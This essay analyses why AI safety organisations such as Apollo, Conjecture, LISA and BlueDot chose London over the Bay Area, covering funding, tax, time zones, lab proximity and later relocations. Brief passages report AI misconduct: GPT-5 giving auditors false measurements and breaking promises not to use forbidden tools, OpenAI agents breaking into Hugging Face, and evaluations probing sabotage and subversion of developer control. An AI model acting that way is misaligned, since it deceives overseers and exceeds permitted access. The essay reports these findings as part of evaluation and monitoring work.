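The exchange rate matters more than any of the smaller items. In 2023 the pound averaged about $1.24. At that rate the same London team would cost $2.96 million, a tenth less than the San Francisco team. An organisation that raises dollars and pays salaries in pounds gains when the pound is weak, but the pound may not stay weak.

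The founders who chose London in 2022 and 2023 probably saved more than this budget suggests. The pound was weaker, and American technology companies generally paid their London engineers a good deal less than their Californian ones. Conjecture promised pay competitive with the largest of those companies. If it meant their London pay, it could keep that promise for less than in San Francisco. Apollo admitted that its salaries at launch were below competitive levels, but rent was lower in London for employees willing to accept them. Cost was therefore a plausible reason for choosing London at the time, but no founder appears to have given it, and LISA's list of reasons omits it.

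### American grants to London organisations

LISA is the clearest example of how American donors can fund work in London. Open Philanthropy gave it £640,000 over two years in November 2023 for a shared office. Open Philanthropy reports giving another £563,600 in July 2024 for LISA's general work. It added £1,268,000 in March 2025.

| Date | Grant | Value in dollars at the time | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
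| November 2023 | £640,000 | $821,248 | Shared office, over two years |
| July 2024 | £563,600 | $739,105 | General support |
| March 2025 | £1,268,000 | $1,647,005 | General support |

Together the grants come to almost £2.5 million, or $3.2 million. Each was in pounds, so a later change in the exchange rate would not have left LISA short of rent money. The first grant came two months after LISA opened its London office. The founders may have expected the money when they opened, but Open Philanthropy had not yet announced its support.

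Apollo also got American money quickly. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* records startup funding awarded in June 2023, the month after Apollo announced itself. A later grant for general support was worth $2,178,700, according to Open Philanthropy. That would pay for the London team in the budget above for about eight months, though Apollo paid less then, so the money could last longer.

To support a foreign organisation, an American private foundation must either establish that the recipient is equivalent to an American public charity or monitor how it spends the money. Apollo avoided much of this work because its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, was already an American charity. A founder in London could therefore receive American donations through a sponsor without moving or even setting up a company.

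### Moving to be near donors

Some older organisations did move to the Bay Area, and some members of the effective altruism movement think the field gathered there partly because these organisations wanted to be closer to their funders. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, started in New York and later worked closely with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna on a joint project that became Open Philanthropy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute started in Atlanta, and its early donors included the Silicon Valley investor Peter Thiel.

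Working near funders could help founders. In July 2022, staff from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, then another large funder, worked alongside researchers from several AI safety organisations at Constellation, the office run by Redwood Research. Someone with a desk there might have lunch with a grantmaker several times a week. The grantmaker could learn whether a young founder was reliable, which is hard to judge from an application, and the founder could learn what funders were looking for.

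These older moves are weak evidence about what a founder needed in 2023, because GiveWell and the institute moved when very few donors cared about their work. By the time Apollo and LISA started, Open Philanthropy had professional staff who assessed applications from many countries. Some other large donors didn't live in California. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype and has long funded AI safety, lives in Estonia.

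A founder could also visit the Bay Area, as Conjecture's team did for a month in 2022, partly to raise money from effective altruist funders. Three or four of its staff regularly worked from the Lightcone office, and the company held a party for a couple of hundred people. The trip took considerable effort for a company of about 20, but much less than moving everyone to California. It suggests that Conjecture's founders thought meeting funders in person was worthwhile.

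The grants show that an organisation could get substantial American support without being in the Bay Area. But they are a biased sample, because London projects that failed to find a donor probably closed without much public trace. They also don't show how much Apollo or LISA would have raised in Berkeley. Apollo said it lost some recruits in its first year because it was short of money, and it might have been less short if its founders had seen donors every week.

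### Venture capital and Conjecture's first round

Bay Area AI companies raised roughly $120 billion in venture capital in 2025, while British startups in all industries raised around $20 billion. Most of the British money goes to London, where it is spread across finance, biotechnology and other industries.

These totals are a poor guide to how easily a company can raise $5 million or $10 million, because a handful of very large deals account for much of the Bay Area figure, including one of $40 billion for OpenAI. Foreign investors also fund companies in Europe, at least those with the best-known founders. Mistral AI raised €105 million in Paris in 2023, within weeks of starting, in a round led by the Silicon Valley firm Lightspeed. In 2024 the London self-driving company Wayve raised just over $1 billion, mainly from SoftBank, Nvidia and Microsoft.

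Conjecture is an earlier and smaller example. It raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors. Besides Friedman, Gross and the Collisons, it named three backers: Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI; Arthur Breitman, who helped create the cryptocurrency Tezos; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Breitman's investment may have come through Alfour, whose previous company worked on the software behind Tezos. Friedman had approached Leahy's online collective before Conjecture existed. At least some of these investors probably already knew the founders or their work, so they had less need to meet the founders in San Francisco before investing.

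The terms were also good, leaving Conjecture's founders in complete control of the company. They argued that a for-profit company could scale up investment quickly, and that appealing to more investors would make it easier to choose ones who supported its mission. That strategy should work best where there are the most investors, which makes London an odd choice. The founders may have thought they could reach the same people from London, as they did for the first round.

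Much more money was available in the Bay Area. Anthropic announced a $580 million round in April 2022, the same month Conjecture introduced itself. Bankman-Fried, who also invested in Conjecture, led that round. But Anthropic's founders had led research at OpenAI, and they planned to train very large models, which costs far more than studying them. Conjecture's founders would not have raised as much just by moving to San Francisco.

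It is harder to tell whether London held Conjecture back later. By mid-2023 the company had not announced a second large funding round, and its staff shrank the following year. FTX's collapse in November 2022 had removed one of Conjecture's backers and a large source of effective altruist money. Conjecture had also changed its research direction, and other researchers disagreed sharply about the quality of its early work. Any of these could have made it hard to raise money in California too.

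### Apollo's new company and its investors

Apollo turned to investors much later, when it became a public benefit corporation in January 2026. Apollo said investors had offered more than it wanted to take in its seed round, a startup's first substantial sale of shares. The round paid for a new product arm. Its product, Watcher, monitors AI coding agents and can block their dangerous actions. Philanthropy still pays for part of Apollo's research and governance work.

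The lead investor was 50Y, also known as Fifty Years, which describes itself as an early-stage firm based in San Francisco. It also has staff in Palo Alto and London, according to the investor database Altss, so its partners may have been able to meet Apollo locally. The other investors were Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, Common Metal, SAIF, Ocean Investment, Progress Fund, and the individuals Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas and Bryan Johnson.

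Like Conjecture, Apollo raised its first round while based in London, but it was better placed to do so because it had nearly three years of published work and was already testing models for several frontier labs. The round shows that an established safety organisation based in London can attract a San Francisco investor. It is less encouraging for new founders with no track record, who are the most likely to need introductions.

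Apollo also had to reassure donors who had paid for its earlier work. An outside firm valued the nonprofit's intellectual property, and the new company bought it at that price. Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, an Apollo adviser, took the seat. A second seat will go to a mission director if the board grows to six. Apollo said it had told philanthropic funders from early on that it might become a company, and had said so publicly in 2023.

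The company's legal home is less clear. Public benefit corporations exist under the laws of American states, and Britain has no identical form, so the new parent company is presumably American, though Apollo did not name a state when it announced the change. Its customers contract with a British company. Apollo Research's *Terms of Service* names Apollo Research AI Ltd, registered in England and Wales, and gives a London address and a telephone number with the area code for Oakland and Berkeley. The British company's registration number suggests that it dates from late 2023, well before the change. It is probably now a subsidiary of the American company, but Apollo does not describe it as one.

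An American parent company would make sense largely regardless of where the staff work. American investors know the legal form, and US tax law can exempt much of their profit on shares in small American companies held for several years. Shares in a British company don't qualify. Startups all over the world have an American parent for reasons like these and keep most of their employees in their home countries.

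The investment may still have drawn Apollo towards California. By May it had opened a three-person office in San Francisco, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). But a company that sells software to AI developers has other reasons to be there, and nothing Apollo has published suggests that its investors asked for the office.

### British tax relief for startups and research

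Britain offers investors in startups unusually generous tax relief. Under the Seed Enterprise Investment Scheme, an investor can take half the price of new shares off their income tax bill, on up to £200,000 of shares a year. A very young company can raise up to £250,000 this way. The Enterprise Investment Scheme is for somewhat larger companies and gives relief of 30 per cent. Under both schemes, investors usually pay no capital gains tax on shares they have held for at least three years.

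These schemes help founders who know wealthy people in Britain, but they don't benefit an investor in San Francisco who pays no British income tax. They therefore can't explain why most of Conjecture's named backers invested in a London company. A nonprofit can't use them unless it has shares to sell. BlueDot and ControlAI are companies limited by guarantee, which have no shares, and LISA is a charity.

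Tax relief for research is worth much more to a company like Conjecture, wherever its investors live. In 2022 a small, loss-making British company could receive a cash payment of up to about 33 per cent of its qualifying research costs, including researchers' salaries. The government cut the rate sharply in April 2023. Since April 2024, a small loss-making company that devotes at least 30 per cent of its spending to research can get back up to 27 per cent. Other companies get about 16 per cent.

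A loss-making London company that qualified for the 27 per cent rate could use this relief to recover about £610,000 on ten researchers, if they spent all their time on qualifying research. Its costs would fall from $3.23 million to $2.40 million. A young American company can set its research credit against payroll taxes, but even if that wiped out the entire $157,000 of Social Security and Medicare tax, the San Francisco team would cost $3.14 million. London would then be about 23 per cent cheaper.

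Charities can't claim this research relief, and American nonprofits can't use the payroll credit. A British nonprofit that isn't a charity might be able to claim if it does research as part of a trade, but courses and political campaigns wouldn't count. Apollo, as a project of an American charity, would have had no obvious way to claim during its first years. Its British company may now be able to claim.

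British charities have other tax advantages. They pay at most a fifth of the normal business rates on premises they use for charitable work, which helps LISA because its main activity is renting and running an office. They can also reclaim 25p from the government for each £1 that a British taxpayer donates, though Open Philanthropy's grants would not qualify.

Conjecture is the only London organisation that could clearly have used the research relief when it chose the city. At the 2022 rate, the relief would have made London much cheaper than San Francisco for a for-profit research company. The scheme was long established, so Conjecture's founders could have known about it before they registered the company, but none of them appears to have mentioned it as a reason for choosing London.

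## Time zones and distance from the American labs

Conjecture, LISA and Apollo all raised American money without leaving London. Working with OpenAI or Anthropic from there is more awkward, because people in San Francisco start work when most Londoners are about to go home.

### How much the working days overlap

London is normally eight hours ahead of San Francisco. If people in both cities work from nine to six, their workdays overlap for one hour, starting at five in the afternoon in London and nine in the morning in San Francisco. The two countries change their clocks on different dates, so for three or four weeks a year the difference is seven hours and the overlap is two.

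| Hours shared with | Berlin | London | Washington | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From London | 8 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| From San Francisco | 0 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| From Berlin | 9 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

London therefore suits an organisation that deals with governments on both sides of the Atlantic. Its staff can call Brussels in the morning and Washington in the afternoon. Apollo Research (2024) wrote in December that its governance team aimed to support the European Union's Code of Practice for AI with research and advice, while the company expanded its partnerships with AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic. The working day in San Francisco overlaps with Washington's for two hours more than London's does, but it doesn't overlap with the working day in Brussels.

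London is only one hour closer to California time than Berlin or Paris, and someone in Berlin can make up that hour by working until seven. A Londoner who works from noon to nine shares four working hours with San Francisco but gives up most evenings. No London founder appears to have given time zones as a reason for choosing the city.

### Testing a model from eight hours away

The time difference causes the most trouble when an evaluator needs quick answers. Suppose a researcher in London is testing an unreleased model and finds at ten in the morning that one of its tools has stopped working. It is two in the morning in San Francisco, so the lab's engineers will probably not reply before five in the afternoon, London time. If their answer raises another question, the researcher has an hour to settle it with them before going home. A problem that takes four or five exchanges might take several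 days to solve this way, compared with an afternoon if everyone worked in the same city.

Losing a day is serious in a short test but only a nuisance in a long one. Labs have sometimes given outside evaluators less than a week with a model before its release, and sometimes more than 20 working days.

The gap can also be useful. A researcher who sends a list of faults at six in the evening gives the engineers eight hours of their own working day to fix them, and can start again at nine the next morning. This works well if the list is clear and complete, but badly if the engineers have to ask what it means.

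Despite the distance and time difference, Apollo tested GPT-5 for OpenAI from London before the model's release in 2025, when Apollo did not yet have a San Francisco office. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 deceived less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, but would still give auditors false measurements and break explicit promises not to use forbidden tools. AISI has done similar work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) described tests that included a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The model played a research assistant at an AI lab, and the testers looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. AISI had staff in San Francisco, so Apollo is better evidence that a team could do this kind of work from London alone.

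### The labs' London offices

A lab's local office might remove the time difference. Fox and colleagues called London the only city outside the Bay Area with offices of all the major labs, giving DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as examples. That was probably true when they wrote it, but it no longer is. Anthropic (2026) says it has six European offices, in London, Dublin, Paris, Zurich, Munich and Milan. It also has one in New York, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Seeks New Manhattan Office Space in NYC Expansion* (2026) reported that it was looking for 250,000 to 450,000 square feet there. Google, Meta and OpenAI also have offices in New York and Paris, so both cities now fit LISA's description of London.

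OpenAI and Anthropic also came to London too late to explain why the first founders chose it. OpenAI announced its London office, its first outside the United States, in June 2023, a month after Apollo's launch, and Anthropic arrived at about the same time. When Conjecture's founders registered their company in March 2022, only DeepMind and Meta, of the four labs, were in London. All four were there by the time LISA was founded, so their presence could have influenced its founders' choice.

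By 2026 the offices were large and growing:

- Google DeepMind's leaders and many of its researchers work at its London headquarters.
- Anthropic had more than 200 people in London in April, about 60 of them safety researchers, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026). It has taken space for about 800.
- OpenAI has taken 88,500 square feet at King's Cross for more than 500 people, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic is expanding its London office to 158,000 square feet* (2026).
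- Meta's London staff work on the whole company's products, not only AI.

All four companies have chosen the same part of the city. CDO Magazine's *Anthropic Expands London Presence with New Office for 800 Employees* (2026) lists Anthropic's new building, DeepMind and Meta as all being in the Knowledge Quarter, the district around King's Cross. Someone from a small safety organisation could visit two or three labs in a day.

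Whether the right people would be in London depends on the purpose of the visit. London has many people to talk to about research. Anthropic's 60 safety researchers alone would be about a tenth of the earlier estimate of roughly 600 people doing technical safety work worldwide in September 2025.

An evaluator who wants to test an unreleased model needs help from others, including the people who train it, the people who run the company's own safety tests and someone who can approve access. At OpenAI and Anthropic, most of them are probably in San Francisco. Anthropic's alignment science team was prioritizing its San Francisco hub in 2026, and some of the growth in London is commercial. Anthropic announced more than 100 new jobs in Dublin and London as part of an expansion of sales to businesses, and described its Zurich office as the research-focused one.

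An evaluator in Berkeley shares one working hour with DeepMind's London headquarters, the same overlap that a London evaluator has with OpenAI's headquarters. A founder who wanted to work with all three companies could not be near all of them, but the Bay Area was near two.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished version of a model, shortly before release, and could test it over the internet. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such testing was no longer enough. A dangerous model might do harm while its developer uses it internally, long before release. Many risks also depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Apollo gave the example of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents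 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tests of a finished model could not have caught that, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher investigated that incident on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR and Redwood are both in Berkeley, a short journey from OpenAI's headquarters. A London team could have flown in, but doing so at such short notice would probably have caused some disruption.

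Months of work inside a lab are harder to arrange from another continent. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access like that of employees. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive it. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR has about 35 employees, so this was roughly a sixth of its staff.

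OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four outside groups: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) said that six of its staff would "work within OpenAI for four months". They are to examine whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their developers' control, and in particular:

- whether training rewards such behaviour
- whether demanding tests can bring it out
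- whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally
- whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

Apollo does not appear to have named the building where the six work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a secure on-site environment among its protocols, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* said that Transluce staff would work on site for six weeks, using OpenAI's devices. Apollo's team is therefore very probably at an OpenAI office, most likely in San Francisco, since most of the people who train the models are there. Some of the work could also happen at OpenAI's London office.

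If the work is in San Francisco, a London employee without US immigration papers could not do it on a visa-free visit, because it lasts four months and such visits are limited to 90 days. Apollo had opened a San Francisco office by May, so it had some staff nearby.

Labs have practical reasons to require evaluators to work on site. Transluce's staff will read models' unedited reasoning and study at least one model that OpenAI has not released, and OpenAI would not want either on a laptop in another country. Much of what evaluators learn also stays inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A researcher in London could read METR's conclusions in the published report but could not check many of the reasons for them.

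Working on site at OpenAI has not given Apollo full access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Transluce likewise said that its access was not comparable to an employee's. For now, evaluators who work off site may be at less of a disadvantage than the word "embedded" suggests.

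None of this could have influenced founders in 2022 or 2023, when working with a lab normally meant running tests remotely and labs had not yet invited outsiders to work in their offices for months. Someone founding an evaluation company today would have a much stronger reason to be in San Francisco.

### Distance and independence

An evaluator who works beside a lab's staff, and perhaps shares friends with them, may find it harder to criticise the lab. Leahy had a similar concern in 2022 when he wanted Conjecture to be a separate bet from the Berkeley groups, though he was thinking more of research ideas than of audits.

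METR has disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from Constellation, a Berkeley research centre that also hosts some lab staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quoted this disclosure and answered no. Gyges argued that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside, as would one whose managers had such ties. The essay is an outsider's polemic, and it doesn't identify any finding that METR softened because of these ties.

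The evidence from people with experience is more mixed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) admitted that the need for good relations with companies had affected METR's process and some of its judgement calls. But that pressure comes from depending on a company for access, so a London evaluator that wants to test the next model faces it too, even if its staff have never met the company's employees socially.

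In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving said that he had underestimated independent research while he was at DeepMind with his "AI lab blinders" on. He thought that safety teams in companies tended to choose from a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because they concentrate on work that is easiest to do inside a lab, and partly because of cultural preference and groupthink. Leaving DeepMind changed his view, even though he stayed in London. He is now returning to the Bay Area for family reasons and plans to start an independent alignment nonprofit there, so he evidently doesn't think that independent research has to be far from the labs.

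London's safety organisations were never very separate from the labs' social circle either. LISA's early residents included at least one remote worker affiliated with Anthropic, and others left to join Anthropic and DeepMind, so its office had some of the same mix of people as Constellation. Fox and colleagues worried about groupthink, but their remedy was to admit researchers with a wide range of approaches, so that they would not all fail for the same reason. Distance doesn't remove financial ties. Gyges objected that METR had received money indirectly from Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving also funded LISA and Apollo.

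The argument for being near the labs is that outsiders learn a great deal from casual conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) how employees help evaluators: "They tell you what you're missing." She complained that none of OpenAI's four groups could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve the company before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more people.

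The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. Even so, an evaluator can learn from a remark over lunch which records to ask for. People in Berkeley and San Francisco hear such remarks without any formal programme, whereas people in London mostly have to wait for a visit or rely on the labs' local staff.

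Evaluators based near the labs can still limit the damage to their independence. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. An organisation with staff in both cities could go further by sending one team to work at the lab and having London colleagues who don't know the lab's employees review the team's report. Apollo has offices in both cities but has not said that it does this.

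## London organisations that later opened in or moved to the Bay Area

Apollo opened its San Francisco office in 2026, three years after it started in London. In the same year, BlueDot moved its headquarters to San Francisco, and Geoffrey Irving left AISI to help start a research organisation in Berkeley. Founding an organisation and expanding one are different problems, so these moves do not necessarily mean that London was a poor place to start. In 2023 BlueDot was a handful of people who needed desks and some colleagues nearby, but by the time it moved, it had raised tens of millions of dollars and was hiring quickly.

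A later move to the Bay Area suggests that London was the founders' second choice only if something had stopped them from going earlier. A founder who wanted to start in San Francisco in 2023 but couldn't get a visa or afford the rent might move once they could, but so might one who preferred London at the time and later changed their mind. Telling these cases apart requires the founder's own account or a record of an earlier attempt to leave, and BlueDot's and Apollo's written announcements include neither.

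An organisation that moves its headquarters to the Bay Area probably prefers it to London, because it has to ask employees to relocate and will lose some who refuse. Opening a second office there is weaker evidence of that preference. The organisation keeps its London staff, lease and contacts, and may want the new office only for work that is hard to do from London, as AISI did when it opened in San Francisco.

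### BlueDot's move to San Francisco

BlueDot worked from LISA for three years, in Moorgate, then Whitechapel and finally Shoreditch. It held its farewell party there too. According to BlueDot Impact's *BlueDot Leaving Party*, the invitation to that event, most of the staff were going to San Francisco to build the new office. (The organisation has no connection with an AI note-taking app in San Francisco that is also called BlueDot.)

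BlueDot Impact announced an expansion to San Francisco in 2025, well before the party, and aimed to open there in the first quarter of 2026. For a time it called itself a London organisation with a San Francisco office. But it was already advertising for someone to set up a San Francisco "headquarters" when it had only eight staff, so it probably never meant the new office to be a small outpost.

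BlueDot Impact's timeline records the change of headquarters but doesn't explain it. *Head of Operations*, its job advertisement for the person who would run the office, describes plans to grow from eight people to more than 25 within a year and, from mid-2026, to host 10 to 20 entrepreneurs at a time while they built new organisations in AI safety and biosecurity.

This work differed from the courses BlueDot had run from London, which are online, so it hardly matters where the staff sit. Entrepreneurs in residence need a building, and they benefit from having investors, advisers and possible co-founders nearby. BlueDot had begun to move in this direction when it was still a five-person team, announcing that it was testing a "startup studio" alongside its courses to help experienced people start new projects. It estimated that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and thought the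 field needed 100,000 by 2030. An organisation with that aim has reason to care more about creating new employers than about running another round of courses.

Erwan, the chief executive, also moved. In MATS's *BlueDot Impact (Dewi Erwan)*, he offers to mentor people who want to found an AI safety company or a large project to bring new people into the field. He says he will be based in San Francisco and can work with them daily if they come to BlueDot's office.

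Judging from the timing and the job descriptions, the most likely reason for the move is that BlueDot wanted to help people found organisations and thought San Francisco was the best place to do it. This doesn't explain why BlueDot preferred San Francisco to London, where LISA had shown that new safety organisations, including BlueDot, could start and grow in a shared office. The new head of operations would have to work with immigration lawyers on visas and find accommodation, so BlueDot expected at least some of the entrepreneurs to come from abroad and didn't choose San Francisco simply because they already lived there.

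Entrepreneur First, a London company that helps people find co-founders and start businesses, made a similar decision outside AI safety. It began requiring all its startups to incorporate in the United States and move to California for the second part of its programme. Its chief executive, Alice Bentinck, told the European startup publication Sifted that she was still very optimistic about British and European talent, but that would-be founders found the Bay Area the most attractive part of the offer. She was promoting her own programme, but she had no obvious reason to exaggerate San Francisco's advantages over the city where her company started. In her model, Europe is a good place to find founders and California is a good place for them to grow, which is compatible with BlueDot's plans.

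The need to raise money doesn't explain BlueDot's move well. By the time it announced the startup studio, it had raised $34 million, all while based in Britain. The total is now $71 million, so more than half has come in since then. Being in San Francisco may have helped it raise some of the later money, but a growing organisation that had already raised large sums would probably have raised more anyway. BlueDot also has an American charity, and American foundations can treat its British company as equivalent to one.

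BlueDot does not seem to have moved to save money either. While it was still expanding from London, it described its salaries as benchmarked on San Francisco technology pay, according to BlueDot Impact's *Work with us*, so staying in London would have saved it little or nothing on wages. BlueDot also gives new staff who relocate to San Francisco $18,000 after tax, according to its spending policy, *Act in BlueDot's best interest*. That would cover about five months' rent on a typical one-bedroom flat in the city. BlueDot suggests spending it on things like temporary accommodation, a deposit or a guarantor service, and encourages new arrivals to take as much time off as they need to find a home.

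Immigration rules didn't stop BlueDot either. It was preparing to move in the months after President Trump announced the $100,000 H-1B fee, and it still offered to sponsor American visas. With $25 million of new funding, it could pay lawyers and wait for a slow application, which it couldn't have done as a handful of people in 2023. Nothing in BlueDot's published history suggests that its founders wanted to be in San Francisco from the beginning, but if they did, this would explain why they didn't move sooner.

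BlueDot is still partly based in London. It plans to grow from 20 people to 50 within a year, but it doesn't say how many will be in each city.

### Apollo's offices in San Francisco and Washington

Apollo Research added offices in the United States but kept its base in London. Around October 2025, it was still advertising in-person jobs in the building it shared with LISA. That winter, it was hiring engineers in London and a national security specialist in Washington, who would take over its relations with American intelligence agencies.

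By 13 May 2026, Apollo Research had three people in an office near Salesforce Park in San Francisco and wanted at least ten there by the end of the year. It announced plans to open a Washington office in June because the US government had become much more interested in its work. Hobbhahn, its chief executive, testified to the US Senate in September about AI systems that deceive their developers.

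The London office was much larger. According to a job advertisement from mid-2026, Apollo Research had about 35 people in London and the rest of Europe, compared with the first three in San Francisco. Even if the San Francisco office grew to ten and nobody else joined in Europe, it would have just over a fifth of the combined staff. Apollo kept recruiting for its research and monitoring teams in both cities.

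Apollo does not appear to have published a newer staff count for San Francisco. If the six staff it assigned to OpenAI in November work at OpenAI's headquarters, either the San Francisco office has grown or some people have come from London.

Apollo explained its Washington office but not its San Francisco one, though its activities suggest some reasons. A San Francisco firm had just led its seed round, and the Bay Area has an unusual number of potential customers for Watcher, its monitoring product. Its monitoring team also wanted to use what it learned from customers to help frontier labs improve their own monitoring. Apollo did none of this work when it started in 2023 as an eight-person research project, so the work could hardly have influenced its founders' choice of city.

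Apollo also offered "internal transfers" to San Francisco. It didn't say which visa these would involve, but the US L-1 visa is meant for such transfers. It lets a company bring over a manager, or an employee with specialised knowledge of its work, who has worked for the company abroad for at least a year, and it has no lottery or annual limit. An organisation can therefore hire a German researcher in London within a few months and, if the researcher qualifies, move them to California later. A founder who starts in San Francisco can't use this route because they have no foreign office.

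A London office can therefore make it easier to staff one in California. Probably no one chose London in 2023 with this advantage in mind, but it means that opening in San Francisco three years later need not count against the earlier decision.

### Geoffrey Irving and Resolution

Of the three moves, Irving's has the clearest stated reason, which has little to do with London's merits as a place to work on AI safety. Tom Reed, a former AISI colleague, asked him about it in an interview for 80,000 Hours, which Reed dates to 29 June 2026. Irving said he had left for family reasons, because it was better for his partner to be back in the United States. He added that the Bay Area and London were "the two places I can do my work".

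There is no sign that Irving was unhappy in London. He also cited family in a written explanation of his departure, in which he called AISI his favourite job so far and invited experienced researchers to apply for his position. He remains an adviser to the institute.

Irving has worked in both places, and his remark treated London as a full alternative to the Bay Area for his kind of research. He didn't mention Paris, Zurich or New York. When two cities are both good enough, a partner's preference can easily decide between them. That may have happened with some founders who chose London in 2022 and 2023, though such a reason would seldom appear in an announcement.

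He co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that launched under the name Sequent. Clark covered the launch in *Import AI 461* in June 2026. Resolution aims to find stronger reasons for confidence that a superintelligent AI would behave well, partly through mathematical theory, which its founders think the large labs neglect. Of the seven people on the founding team, Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from AISI. Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus, a research group that uses a mathematical theory of learning to study how neural networks develop.

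Resolution has a large in-person base in Berkeley and remote researchers in London, Melbourne and elsewhere. It aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, which could make it larger than Apollo is now. The founders initially set out to raise $100 million to $150 million, and Coefficient Giving has agreed to provide up to $160 million. That is about 50 times what the same funder gave LISA between 2023 and 2025.

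The founders argue for bringing people together in one building. They think science moves fastest when talented researchers with different approaches talk regularly, and they worry that separate organisations share ideas too slowly. If superintelligence is only a few years away, two groups that compare notes every six months will do so only a few times. One large organisation can also spread the cost of good security, which labs may demand before they share their most advanced models.

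All of this supports working in the same place, but it doesn't favour Berkeley over London. LISA's founders made much the same case for a shared building in London. Resolution's research directors will report to Irving, and he needed to be in the Bay Area, so his family's move may have decided the location for everyone else. Berkeley also has several established research groups that Resolution could collaborate with, and it is close to the labs whose methods the founders hope to change. Either reason might have been enough on its own. The founders believe strongly in sharing a building, but they have made exceptions for people they wanted to hire, who work remotely from London and Melbourne.

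Resolution's founders considered joining a lab but decided against it because they wanted to be free to speak out if they found that alignment was harder than the companies expected, and to avoid being drawn into the same few lines of research as everyone else. Leahy made a similar argument in 2022 for putting Conjecture in another country. Resolution's founders evidently think that having their own organisation gives them enough independence, even a short train ride from OpenAI.

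Other researchers from AISI's alignment team, which had run a £30 million research programme called the Alignment Project, are joining the three founders at Resolution. Irving said in the interview that AISI finds it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior ones, so the senior researchers it has lost will be harder to replace. Resolution will be centred in Berkeley, but those who work for it from London will still be part of the local field.

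### Organisations that stayed

Of the five organisations that made up the London group in 2023, only BlueDot has moved its headquarters.

| Organisation | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Conjecture | No announced move from London |
| BlueDot Impact | Headquarters in San Francisco, with some staff in London |
| Apollo Research | Largest office in London, with offices in San Francisco and Washington |
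| LISA | Still in London, now in Shoreditch |
| ControlAI | Based in London, with an American arm |

LISA's purpose is to run a shared office in London, so staying was hardly a choice. Its survival is still some evidence that others want to be there. BlueDot was a tenant for three years, and other organisations and training programmes still use the office.

It is harder to tell why Conjecture stayed in London. Its leaders may have liked the city, or the company may have lacked the money or a reason to leave. Conjecture was shrinking by 2024, so a lack of money is possible. Leahy now leads ControlAI's American work, but ControlAI campaigns for laws on both sides of the Atlantic, so it would need people in the United States whatever its leaders thought of London.

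London organisations tend to expand to Washington more than to San Francisco for political work. The largest recent example is GovAI, an AI policy think tank that started at Yale and now has its main office in London. GovAI (2026) announced in November that it had opened a permanent Washington office within the past year and hopes to expand its American policy team from five people to dozens, which it called one of its central goals. Together with Apollo's new office, this suggests that some of the recent expansion is towards the American government and would have happened wherever the AI companies were based.

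### Movement from America to London

Much less movement has been visible in the other direction. No American AI safety organisation appears to have moved its headquarters to London in 2025 or 2026, or announced a first London office on the scale of BlueDot's in San Francisco. MATS, which started in Berkeley, has a substantial London programme, but it has been there since 2023. The large American arrivals have been frontier labs rather than safety organisations.

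An American nonprofit that wants two researchers in London can let them work remotely or rent desks at LISA without announcing it. Resolution's London staff would have gone unnoticed if its founders had not mentioned them in a longer announcement. A count of new offices therefore understates how much American organisations use London, though a move as large as a relocated headquarters would probably be noticed.

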